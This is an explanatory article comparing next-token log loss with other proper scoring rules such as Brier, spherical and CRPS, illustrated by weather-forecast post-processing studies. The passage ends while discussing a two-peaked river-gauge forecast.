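# What next-token log loss rewards and ignores compared with distance-sensitive objectives

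## How a probability forecast is scored

A scoring rule is a function that takes a probability forecast and the actual outcome and returns a number. Weather services use scoring rules to check their forecasts, and economists use them to get people to state what they really believe. In machine learning, they serve as training objectives, and an optimiser adjusts a model's parameters to improve the score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) write in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

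Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do most of their learning under a single scoring rule, log loss. It depends on the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and on nothing else in the forecast. Other rules take the whole forecast into account, or limit the damage from any one surprise, or charge less for a near miss than for a wild one. Scores appear here as losses, so lower is better, and logarithms are natural. (Part of the literature writes the same scores as rewards, with the sign reversed.)

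### From logits to log loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a few digits or a punctuation mark, drawn from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. After processing the tokens so far, the network outputs one real number for every entry in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities:

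$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one, which makes it positive, and dividing by the total so that the results sum to one. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Finite logits never produce a probability of exactly zero.

The training text supplies the outcome. If the next token is $y$, the log loss is

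$$L_{\log}(p, y) = -\ln p_y$$

which is 0 if the model was certain of $y$, 0.693 if it gave $y$ one half, 4.6 if it gave $y$ one in a hundred, and larger without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. Adding this up over a body of text and minimising it is the same thing as maximum likelihood estimation, the standard way of fitting statistical models since long before neural networks.

### Proper scores

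Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. She could say 70%, but if some other number earned a better score on average, she would have a reason to say that instead. Write $S(p, q) = \sum_y q_y S(p, y)$ for the expected loss of the forecast $p$ when outcomes really follow the distribution $q$. The score is *proper* if

$$S(q, q) \le S(p, q) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

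and *strictly proper* if equality holds only when $p = q$. Under a strictly proper score the truth is the one best thing to say.

Some sensible-looking scoring rules reward exaggeration. The simplest rewards the forecaster with the probability she gave to the outcome, a loss of $-p_y$. If our forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, her expected loss is $-(0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3) = -0.58$ if she reports 70%, but a lower $-0.7$ if she claims rain is certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give this linear score as an example of an improper rule with intuitive appeal. Under log loss, her expected loss is lowest when she reports what she believes: 0.61 for 70%, compared with 0.76 for 90% and infinity for certainty.

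The average loss over a large corpus approximates the expected loss under the distribution that produced the corpus, so a strictly proper score is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities match that distribution. This holds whether or not the model has beliefs.

Log loss is one strictly proper score among infinitely many. For a forecast over a list of categories, the two best-known alternatives are the Brier score and the spherical score:

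$$L_{\text{Brier}}(p, y) = (1 - p_y)^2 + \sum_{j \ne y} p_j^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{sph}}(p, y) = -\frac{p_y}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}}$$

The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast vector and the vector with a one at the outcome and zeros elsewhere. It runs from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no events, many people keep only one of the two squared terms, which halves the score. The spherical score is minus the probability of the outcome divided by the Euclidean length of the forecast vector, and runs from −1 to 0.

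When the outcome is a number such as a temperature, there is more to work with. Let $F(x)$ be the forecast probability that the value will be at most $x$. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares this cumulative curve with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

At each threshold $x$ the integrand is a yes-or-no Brier score for the question "will it be $x$ or less?", and the CRPS adds these up over all thresholds. An equivalent formula uses two independent draws $X$ and $X'$ from the forecast:

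$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}\lvert X - y\rvert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lvert X - X'\rvert$$

The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second reduces this penalty for forecasts that are spread out, and without it a forecaster would do best to name a single value. For a single-value forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error, in the outcome's units. This second formula also needs only samples, which helps with models that can generate outcomes but cannot state their probabilities.

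The energy score extends the idea to vectors. It replaces the absolute difference with Euclidean distance raised to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 2:

$$\text{ES}(P, y) = \mathbb{E}\lVert X - y\rVert^{\beta} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - X'\rVert^{\beta}$$

In one dimension with $\beta = 1$, this score is the CRPS. Both scores are strictly proper if the average distances in their formulas are finite.

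### Three forecasts of 18 degrees

Suppose the temperature at noon turns out to be 18 degrees, and three forecasts had each given 18 a probability of one half. Forecast A put the other half on 19, forecast B put it on 60, and forecast C spread it over fifty other values, giving each 0.01.

| Forecast | Log loss | Brier | Spherical | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: half on 18, half on 19 | 0.693 | 0.5 | −0.707 | 0.25 |
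| B: half on 18, half on 60 | 0.693 | 0.5 | −0.707 | 10.5 |
| C: half on 18, 0.01 on each of fifty others | 0.693 | 0.255 | −0.990 | depends on which fifty |

Log loss is $-\ln 0.5$ in every row. The Brier score is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ for A and B, and $0.25 + 50 \times 0.0001 = 0.255$ for C, because the squares of C's fifty small probabilities are tiny. C therefore scores much better than A, although A was never more than a degree off. For the CRPS, A's forecast curve is at 0.5 between 18 and 19, where the step is already at 1. Squaring that gap of 0.5 and multiplying by the width of 1 gives 0.25. B has the same gap over a width of 42, which gives 10.5. C's CRPS depends on where its remaining probability lies. It is about 1.1 if the fifty values are the twenty-five on either side of 18, and about 4.3 if they run from 19 to 68. Either way, C is worse than A and better than B.

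Three properties explain the differences between the scores in the table. A score is *local* if it depends only on the probability (or, for continuous quantities, the density) that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. It is *bounded* if the loss on one outcome cannot exceed a fixed limit. It is *distance-sensitive* if it penalizes probability placed far from the outcome more than probability placed near it.

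Locality, a limit on losses, and credit for near misses are separate properties of a score. The only logical link between them is that a local score cannot be distance-sensitive, because it ignores the probabilities given to outcomes near the one that occurred. Replacing log loss with a non-local score guarantees neither a limit on losses nor credit for near misses.

| Score | Local | Bounded | Distance-sensitive |
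|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | yes | no | no |
| Brier, spherical | no | yes | no |
| CRPS, energy score | no | no | yes |
| Energy-type score with a Gaussian kernel | no | yes | yes |

Waghmare and Ziegel describe a large family of scores that keep the two-term form of the CRPS but replace distance with another measure of dissimilarity. One such measure is $1 - e^{-(x-y)^2/\lambda}$, which grows with distance at first and then levels off at 1, so near misses get partial credit and the penalty for any miss is limited. The CRPS has no upper limit when values can be any real number, but it does when their range is finite. For temperatures between −50 and 50, it cannot exceed 100.

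Boundedness matters when something improbable happens. If a forecast gave the outcome one chance in a million, the log loss is $-\ln 10^{-6} = 13.8$, and at one in a billion it is 20.7. The Brier score is at most 2 in both cases, and changing the probability from a millionth to a billionth alters it only around the sixth decimal place. If the forecast spread the rest of its probability over very many outcomes, the Brier score would be close to 1. The CRPS barely depends on such small probabilities. When the outcome is 18, a forecast with all but a millionth of its probability on 19 gives a CRPS of about 1, and one with all but a millionth on 60 gives about 42.

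Unlike the other two properties, distance-sensitivity requires a distance between outcomes. Values in degrees already have one, but entries in a vocabulary do not. In a softmax layer, the tokens "18", "19" and "60" are just three positions in a list whose order has no meaning. Anyone who wants to train a language model with a distance-sensitive score therefore has to supply the distance.

### The only proper local score

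Log loss has company in two rows of that table but none in its own, and this is a theorem. It goes back to Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces*, state it for forecasts that give every outcome some probability: if there are more than two possible outcomes, a score that depends only on the outcome $y$ and on $p_y$ is proper if and only if it has the form

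$$S(p, y) = a(y) - \lambda \ln p_y, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

and it is then strictly proper. The term $a(y)$ does not involve the forecast and $\lambda$ only sets the scale, so up to trivial changes this is log loss.

The proof is short, at least for differentiable scores. Let $s_y(p_y)$ be a proper local score. Its expected value $\sum_y q_y s_y(p_y)$ must be smallest at $p = q$, among all $p$ that sum to one. The usual condition for a constrained minimum is that $q_y s_y'(q_y)$ takes the same value $\mu$ for every outcome $y$. Now hold $q_1$ fixed and shift probability between outcomes 2 and 3. Since $q_1 s_1'(q_1)$ does not change, neither does $\mu$, so $q_2 s_2'(q_2)$ stays constant while $q_2$ varies. The derivative of $s_2$ is therefore a constant divided by its argument, which makes $s_2$ a logarithm.

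The argument needs the third outcome because, with only two, fixing $q_1$ also fixes $q_2$ and leaves no probability to shift. Every score for a yes-or-no forecast, including the Brier score, is local anyway: it depends only on the probability of what happened, because the probability of rain determines the probability of no rain.

For continuous quantities, the result holds under smoothness conditions, with the density at the outcome in place of the probability, provided "local" means that the score depends on the forecast only through that density. In *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012) also let the score depend on derivatives of the density at the outcome, and found a large class of further proper rules. These exist if and only if the highest derivative is of even order. In next-token prediction, the outcomes are entries in a list, so there are no such derivatives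 and log loss remains the only proper local rule.

Anyone who wants a bounded proper score for three or more outcomes therefore has to give up locality, since log loss is unbounded. Forecasters have argued for decades about whether a score should be local, and this doesn't settle the question.

### Log loss inside a language model

Training changes the logits, through the network's weights, so what matters in practice is the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. Substituting the softmax formula into the log loss gives

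$$-\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$ again. The first term contributes −1 if $k$ is the observed token and nothing otherwise. So

$$\frac{\partial L_{\log}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}\{k = y\}$$

A gradient descent step raises the logit of the observed token $y$ in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. These changes sum to zero. If we average over outcomes drawn from the true distribution $q$, the derivative of the loss with respect to token $k$'s logit becomes $p_k - q_k$, which is zero for every token only when the forecast $p$ equals $q$.

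Log loss is unbounded, but its gradient in the logits is bounded. An observed token with probability one in a million gets an upward push of 0.999999 on its logit, and one with probability one in a billion gets hardly any more. (The Brier score's push on the observed logit has an extra factor of $p_y$, so it nearly vanishes for such tokens.) Log loss is also local in its value but not in its gradient. Forecasts A and B above have the same log loss, but the downward push of 0.5 falls on 19 in A and on 60 in B. Log loss ignores distance in the sense that this push is equally strong in both cases, even though the loss moves every logit.

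The logarithm has another convenient consequence. A language model gives a whole text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$-\ln p(x) = -\ln \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The log losses of the successive tokens add up to the log loss of the whole text, so the total loss is the same whether we treat the model as forecasting tokens or documents.

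The log losses of the tokens in a text add up to the log loss of the whole text, but Brier losses do not add up this way. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and a model gives each a probability of one half at both steps of a two-token text. Each step has a Brier loss of 0.5, for a total of 1. As a forecast over whole texts, the same model gives a probability of one quarter to each of the four possible texts, and its Brier loss is $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. The log loss is the same either way: $0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386 = -\ln 0.25$.

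The Brier and spherical scores cannot be computed directly for whole texts, because they contain a sum over all possible outcomes, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ texts of twenty tokens. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) instead apply the score to each token forecast separately and add the results. The total is still smallest when every conditional distribution is right, which makes the distribution over whole texts right too. But this total is a different objective from the Brier score of the text, and away from the optimum the two can rank a pair of models differently. Log loss avoids this problem because the log loss of a text equals the sum of the log losses of its tokens.

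### Why one optimum can lead to different models

If every strictly proper score has its minimum at the truth, one might wonder why the choice should matter. The answer lies in what the scores charge for forecasts that are *not* the truth. Subtract the expected loss of the perfect forecast from the expected loss of the actual one, and what remains is the excess loss, the part that comes from being wrong. (The part subtracted can be large. Nobody can predict the next word of a novel with certainty, so even a perfect model of text would have a positive log loss.)

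For log loss the excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the forecast $p$ from the truth $q$:

$$-\sum_y q_y \ln p_y + \sum_y q_y \ln q_y = \sum_y q_y \ln \frac{q_y}{p_y}$$

For the Brier score the expected loss is $1 - 2\sum_y p_y q_y + \sum_y p_y^2$, and subtracting its value at $p = q$ leaves the squared distance

$$\sum_y (p_y - q_y)^2$$

For the CRPS the excess is the squared gap between the two cumulative curves, with $F$ for the forecast and $G$ for the truth:

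$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - G(x)\right)^2 dx$$

All three measures are zero only for a perfect forecast, but KL divergence depends on ratios of probabilities, the Brier excess on differences, and the CRPS excess on differences that persist over a stretch of the number line. For example, three tokens might have true probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001. One forecast assigns them 0.9, just under 0.1, and one in a billion. A second assigns 0.88, 0.119 and 0.001, which is exact for the rare token and slightly off for the common ones. The KL divergence is 0.0128 for the first forecast and 0.0020 for the second, so the second scores better. The Brier excess is 0.000002 for the first and 0.0008 for the second, so the first scores better by a factor of 400.

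This starts to matter when the truth is out of reach. A misspecified model is one that cannot represent the true distribution whatever its parameters. Given unlimited data, as Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014) set out in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, such a model settles on the member of its family with the smallest excess loss, and which member that is depends on the score. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, has a neat case. The truth is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and there are two forecasts, both centred correctly: one has a standard deviation $\sigma$ greater than 1 and the other has $1/\sigma$. Log loss ranks the wide forecast first, the CRPS ranks the narrow one first, and the spherical score is a tie. With $\sigma = 2$, the excess log loss works out at 0.32 for the wide forecast and 0.81 for the narrow one, while the excess CRPS is 0.092 and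 0.046. A model that could only produce these two distributions would end up with different ones under the two scores, and no amount of data would bring them together. (Du warns against concluding that either score favours wide or narrow forecasts in general.)

A large neural network is far more flexible than that, so misspecification may matter less for it, though how much less is an empirical question. Finite data also affects the estimates, even for a model that could represent the truth. Dawid and colleagues show that, under regularity conditions, minimising any proper score leads to the right parameters as the sample grows, but the scatter of the estimates in finite samples depends on the score. When the model is correct, log loss reaches the Fisher information, the classical benchmark for large samples. They also note that likelihood methods can behave quite poorly when the model is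 even slightly wrong.

When a normal distribution with its standard deviation fixed at 1 degree is fitted to five thermometer readings (17.5, 18, 18, 18.5 and 28), the fitted centre depends on the score. Log loss puts it at the mean, 20.0, which is more than a degree from every reading. The CRPS puts it at about 18.3, because each reading's influence on the centre is capped. The quadratic score, which is the Brier score's counterpart for densities, weights each reading by the density that the fitted curve gives it. The reading of 28 is ten standard deviations from 18, so its weight is practically zero and the centre stays at 18.0. Whether 18.0 is the better answer depends on whether the fifth reading came from a broken thermometer or a hot afternoon, which can't be determined from the score.

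Language is an extreme case of finite data. Most long passages occur only once in a corpus, so for most contexts the training text supplies a single next token rather than a distribution. For these contexts, every strictly proper score is minimised on the training data by a model that has memorised the corpus and gives probability 1 to the token that came next. Useful models memorise far less and generalise from similar contexts, and different scores can favour different ways of dividing the remaining probability.

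Two losses with the same minimum can still train a model differently, because their slopes can differ greatly elsewhere. Training starts from random weights, follows the gradient for a limited number of steps, and stops before reaching a minimum. In the three-token example, correcting the forecast that nearly omits the rare token would improve the expected Brier loss by only two millionths, so an optimiser with noisy gradients and a fixed number of steps may never correct it. Log loss penalises that omission more than the other error in the example.

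## Temperature forecasts fitted by log score and by CRPS

Weather forecasters have compared log score and CRPS by fitting the same model to the same data and changing only the score. The model has fewer than ten coefficients, so an optimiser can usually run until the fit stops improving. If the two fits still differ, the score is the likely reason.

### Correcting an ensemble by regression

A weather centre runs its physical model of the atmosphere many times, each time from slightly different starting conditions. These runs form an ensemble, and their spread gives a first estimate of the forecast's uncertainty. The spread is usually too small. If the real temperature behaved like one more member of a five-member ensemble, it would fall between the lowest and highest members about 67% of the time. For the University of Washington's ensemble over the Pacific Northwest in spring 2000, it did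 so 28.7% of the time. Ensembles can also be consistently too warm or too cold, for instance at an Alpine station in a valley too narrow for the model's grid to represent.

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, corrected both faults with a regression. The corrected forecast is a normal distribution,

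$$Y \sim N\left(a + b_1 X_1 + \dots + b_m X_m,\; c + d S^2\right)$$

where $X_1, \dots, X_m$ are the members' forecasts and $S^2$ is their variance. The coefficients $a$ and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ remove the bias and give more weight to the more useful members. The other two, $c$ and $d$, turn the ensemble's spread into a realistic variance. If the spread carries no information about the error, $d$ comes out near zero and the forecast has the same width every day. Many later studies use only the ensemble mean in place of the separate members.

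The coefficients have to come from past forecasts and observations, and the classical way to get them is maximum likelihood, which means minimising log loss. (Meteorologists call it the log score, or the ignorance score.) For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The second term grows with the square of the error. An outcome five standard deviations from the centre adds 12.5, or 25 times as much as an outcome one standard deviation away. The CRPS of the same forecast grows roughly in proportion to the error, from $0.60\sigma$ at one standard deviation to $4.44\sigma$ at five. A few days with extreme errors can therefore dominate a fit by log loss, so Gneiting and colleagues minimised the CRPS instead.

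They also ran both fits on the same data, training on the latest 40 days of forecasts each time and testing on 39 days. They looked at the central interval that should contain two thirds of the observations:

| | Log-loss fit | CRPS fit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature: observations inside the interval | 72.7% | 68.6% |
| Temperature: average width (degrees) | 5.92 | 5.43 |
| Pressure: observations inside the interval | 68.1% | 65.9% |
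| Pressure: average width (millibars) | 4.92 | 4.71 |

The log-loss fit produced wider intervals, which contained more observations than they should have. Gneiting and colleagues judged the CRPS fit clearly better, although the average scores hardly differed. For temperature, the test CRPS was 1.606 for the CRPS fit and 1.615 for the log-loss fit. The CRPS fit also scored slightly better on test log loss, which it had not minimised, with 2.487 against 2.490. These results came from one region in one spring, but many meteorologists later adopted CRPS fitting and often found the same thing.

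### Eleven stations in central Europe

Both scores are strictly proper, so with enough data and a correct model the two fits should agree. *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models* (Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues, 2018) investigates when and why they don't. The study used temperature forecasts for 11 stations from the 50-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, covering 2011 to 2016 and lead times from 6 to 96 hours. Each combination of station and lead time had its own regression, for a total of 311 regressions and 581,076 pairs of forecast and observation. The centre of the fitted forecast depended on the ensemble mean and the time of year, and its width depended on the ensemble's standard deviation. Every fit was tested on data not used in training.

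The study also varied the shape of the distribution, using the usual Gaussian (normal), the logistic, and Student's t. The logistic has somewhat heavier tails than the Gaussian. Student's t has an extra parameter, the degrees of freedom, that controls the weight of the tails. They are very heavy when it is small and approach those of the Gaussian as it grows. The study fitted each shape once by log loss and once by CRPS.

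They checked the results with calibration histograms. For each observation $y$, the histogram records $F(y)$, the probability the forecast gave to values up to $y$. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the histogram is flat. A hump in the middle means too many observations fell near the centre of the forecast, so the forecasts were too wide. Piles at both ends mean too many fell in the tails, as happens when forecasts are too narrow.

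In 24-hour forecasts at an Alpine station, the Gaussian fits had both faults. Their histograms were W-shaped, with a hump in the middle and a peak at each end. The CRPS fit had a smaller hump than the log-loss fit but higher peaks at the ends, and its forecasts were sharper at every lead time. At some lead times, the 90% interval contained too many observations under the log-loss fit and too few under the CRPS fit. Whether CRPS improves calibration therefore depends on which interval one checks, and it looks good on the two-thirds interval that Gneiting and colleagues used.

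When Student's t replaced the Gaussian, the two fits at this station were nearly identical and both histograms were close to flat. The heavier tails helped almost everywhere else too. Student's t had a better log loss than the Gaussian in 97% of the regressions fitted by log loss and 93% of those fitted by CRPS. It had a better CRPS in 86% and 80%, respectively. The logistic distribution achieved most of the same average gain, and it was better calibrated 18 hours ahead, where the tails of Student's t were too heavy. The median estimate of the degrees of freedom was about 9 under log loss and about 11 under CRPS, so the log-loss fits tended to have slightly heavier tails.

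The true coefficients are unknown for real data, so Gebetsberger and colleagues also ran simulations. They generated 5,000 forecasts and observations with errors from a logistic distribution, fitted models to them, and repeated this a thousand times. When the fitted model was also logistic, both scores recovered the true coefficients on average, and the log loss estimates varied slightly less because maximum likelihood is efficient in large samples. When the fitted model was Gaussian, both scores widened the forecast distributions to accommodate the extreme observations, and log loss widened them more. Raising the sample size to 50,000 made the two logistic fits almost identical, but the Gaussian fits still showed the W shape.

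The study recommends neither score. It treats a difference between the two fits as a sign that the assumed distribution has the wrong tails and should be replaced with a better one.

### Too wide and too narrow

Du's pair of wrong forecasts, one twice as wide as the truth and one half as wide, helps to explain the gap. For a normal forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$, centred correctly on a normal truth with standard deviation 1, the excess log loss is

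$$\ln\sigma + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The wide forecast's excess is $0.693 + 0.125 - 0.5 = 0.318$, and the narrow one's is $-0.693 + 2 - 0.5 = 0.807$. The middle term goes to infinity as the forecast narrows, because outcomes land further out in its tails, whereas the loss grows only logarithmically with $\sigma$ as the forecast widens.

For the CRPS, the average distance between two independent normal draws leads to an equally short formula:

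$$\frac{\sqrt{2(1+\sigma^2)} - 1 - \sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

Under CRPS, a forecast's excess score never exceeds 0.234 as it narrows, even to a single point, but grows roughly in proportion to its width as it widens.

The wide forecast's excess CRPS of 0.092 is exactly twice the narrow one's 0.046. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, trace this to two properties of the excess. It stays the same if forecast and truth change places, and it doubles if both become twice as wide. Write $d(\sigma, \tau)$ for the excess when the forecast has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the truth has $\tau$. Then

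$$d(2, 1) = d(1, 2) = 2\, d(\tfrac{1}{2}, 1)$$

The argument holds for any distribution that one can stretch or shrink, not just the normal, and for any factor. The narrow forecast scores better under the CRPS and the energy score, but the wide forecast scores better under the quadratic score, because doubling both widths halves the excess. The two always tie under the spherical score.

Log loss follows no such rule, because KL divergence changes when forecast and truth are swapped. The wide forecast does better when the distributions are normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull or gamma. These are most of the examples that Buchweitz and colleagues could find. The narrow forecast does better for the inverse gamma distribution, and the two tie for the Cauchy. Du's warning against generalising therefore holds for log loss, but the CRPS does have a general result.

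That result applies to forecasts whose standard deviations are wrong by the same factor. If they are wrong by the same amount instead, at 1.5 and 0.5, the excess CRPS is 0.028 for the wide forecast and 0.046 for the narrow one, so the overconfident forecast does not always get the better CRPS.

The asymmetry can change who wins a forecasting contest. In data from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected many teams' predictions of deaths, Buchweitz and colleagues found that teams with relatively flat forecasts generally ranked at least as high under log loss as under CRPS. Among the ten leading teams, one came fourth under log loss and eighth under CRPS, and another came sixth under log loss and second under CRPS.

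A regression can pick any width, not just 2 or 0.5, and if the errors really were normal with a standard deviation of 1, both scores would lead it to 1. The asymmetry matters when no single width is right. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 on nine calm days out of ten and 3 on the tenth, wild day, and nothing in the ensemble distinguishes the two kinds of day. The combined errors then have heavier tails than any normal distribution. A forecast of 1 on a wild day has an excess log loss of 2.90, and a forecast of 3 on a calm day has an excess of 0.65. In CRPS, the excess is 0.27 for either mistake. Because calm days are nine times as common, they largely determine the width fitted by CRPS, while under log loss the rare wild days pull it upward.

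The best single normal forecast has a standard deviation of 1.34 under log loss and 1.12 under CRPS. Its intervals would contain these shares of the outcomes:

| Interval | Log-loss fit | CRPS fit |
|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 75.9% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 92.9% | 88.8% |
| 99% | 97.5% | 96.3% |

This toy example reproduces the pattern from the Alpine station, including a 90% interval that is too wide under log loss and too narrow under CRPS. Both fits underestimate how often extreme outcomes occur. Only 1% of outcomes should fall outside the 99% interval, but 2.5% do under log loss and 3.7% do under CRPS. The log-loss fit is closer because log loss penalizes surprising outcomes more heavily, but the tails of a normal distribution are still too thin for these data.

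### Extreme winds

People who issue storm warnings care more about those tails than about ordinary days. Training can emphasize the tails by multiplying the loss by a weight that is larger when the observed wind was strong. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (Wessel, Ferro and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the CRPS on 48-hour wind forecasts for 124 British stations, using a normal distribution cut off at zero. The CRPS improved by 26% on the test days with extreme winds. Over all days, however, the model predicted extremes far too often, and its Brier score for whether the wind would exceed the threshold was 18% worse.

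Such a weight makes the score improper. If the true density is $g(y)$ and an outcome $y$ has weight $w(y)$, the best forecast under a weighted log loss is no longer $g(y)$ but a density proportional to $w(y)g(y)$. With a true storm probability of 10% and a weight of five on days when a storm occurs, the forecaster does best by announcing $0.5/(0.5 + 0.9)$, or 36%. (This is hedging in the old sense of saying something other than what one believes.)

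The CRPS offers a way out, because it is a sum of Brier scores over all thresholds and one can weight the thresholds instead of the outcomes:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(x)\left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

The weights no longer depend on the outcome, and the score stays proper. The simplest choice sets $w(x)$ to 1 above some threshold and to 0 below it. The resulting threshold-weighted CRPS depends on the total probability the forecast puts below the threshold, but not on how that probability is distributed there. Log loss needs a different fix, the censored likelihood score, which uses the forecast density for outcomes above the threshold and the total forecast probability below the threshold for all other outcomes.

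With the threshold at each station's 90th percentile, training on the weighted score improved that score on test data by about 1.3% on average and 2.5% at most. The ordinary CRPS became 3.6% worse. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues call this a body-tail trade-off, and it is a bad one for anyone who also needs forecasts for ordinary days. They got a better result by training on the sum of the CRPS and twenty times the weighted score, which kept nearly all of the gain while making the CRPS only 1.6% worse. Fits to single stations gained little, because extremes are rare and the method needs a lot of data. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) extends the approach to convolutional neural networks and tunable weight functions.

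The British study also included log-loss fits, which did worse than the CRPS fits on both the ordinary and the weighted score. At thresholds well above the 90th percentile, the model trained on the weighted score was much better calibrated than the log-loss or CRPS fits. Log loss penalizes surprises more heavily, but this gave it no advantage with extreme winds.

The choice of score can matter even when the model is correct. In a simulation, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues drew 1,000 values from a mixture with two unknown parameters, one for the location of its main body and one for the heaviness of its tail. The CRPS determined the location precisely but left the tail parameter undetermined, and the weighted CRPS did the reverse.

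### Better models with the same tails

If a forecast's tails are wrong because the model assumes the wrong distribution, a more flexible model should help, as Student's t did for temperature. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, using 72-hour wind forecasts for the same British stations. They trained three kinds of model on the CRPS: the linear regression, a neural network that outputs the parameters of a truncated normal distribution, and a generative network that produces samples and assumes no particular shape. They treated winds above 12.5 metres per second, about one observation in forty, as extreme. To count as calibrated in the tail, a model had to predict both the frequency of these winds and the distribution of their strengths correctly.

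None of the three kinds of model was reliably calibrated for extremes. The regression looked fine on an ordinary calibration check, but its tail was too light. The researchers trained each network 100 times from different random starting points. The copies of the first network had nearly the same CRPS and ordinary calibration, yet some were reasonably calibrated in the tail and others were badly off. All 100 copies of the generative network were miscalibrated there, even though it assumes no fixed shape for the forecast distribution. Evidently, models with a good average CRPS can still differ greatly in the tail, depending on random details of training.

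The study tried two remedies. One added five times the threshold-weighted CRPS to the loss. The other added five times a direct measure of tail miscalibration. The table gives the change relative to plain CRPS training, with positive numbers for improvements:

| Model and added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.1% |
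| Regression, tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.8% |
| Neural network, weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.1% |
| Neural network, tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.1% |
| Generative network, weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.2% |
| Generative network, tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −1.0% |

The −187% looks worse than it is because the regression's overall miscalibration was small to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail improved by more than the rest deteriorated. The weighted CRPS still looks like the safer remedy, since it removed nearly half of the tail miscalibration in every model while barely worsening CRPS. The direct penalty barely helped the first network on average, and it slightly worsened copies whose tails were already well calibrated. All of these models started from CRPS training, so the experiment doesn't show how networks trained on log loss would have done.

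By contrast, Baran and Mihalina (2026), in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, added to the CRPS a small penalty on the width of the central interval that should contain 96.2% of observations. They trained five neural networks with this loss to forecast temperature as a normal distribution at 122 European stations. The intervals became 8.2% to 12.5% narrower, and the test CRPS fell slightly for all five networks.

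Part of this improvement must come from the optimisation. Four of the five penalised networks had a lower training CRPS than their unpenalised counterparts. A penalty cannot lower the smallest CRPS that a network could reach on its training data, so in those four cases training without the penalty had stopped short of the minimum.

Baran and Mihalina describe the loss of coverage, about 2%, as minimal, but four of the five networks covered too few observations even without the penalty. In one of them, 5.6% of observations fell outside the interval without the penalty and 7.8% with it, when the share should have been 3.8%. Its average CRPS still improved, from 0.949 to 0.943.

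## A forecast with two peaks and the dispute over locality

The fitted temperature forecasts had a single peak, so the scores disagreed mainly about its width. Some quantities call for two peaks. Suppose a river gauge below a dam will read one metre under normal if the gate stays shut and one metre over if it opens, and a forecaster gives each reading a probability of one half. For an outcome $y$ anywhere between −1 and +1, the average distance between forecast and outcome is

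$$\tfrac{1}{2}(y + 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - y) = 1$$

Two independent draws from the forecast are equal half the time and differ by 2 otherwise, so their average distance is 1. The CRPS subtracts half of that, which gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for every $y$ in this range. A reading of 0, to which the forecaster gave no probability, therefore gets the same CRPS as a reading of +1. The log loss is 0.693 at either peak and infinite at 0.

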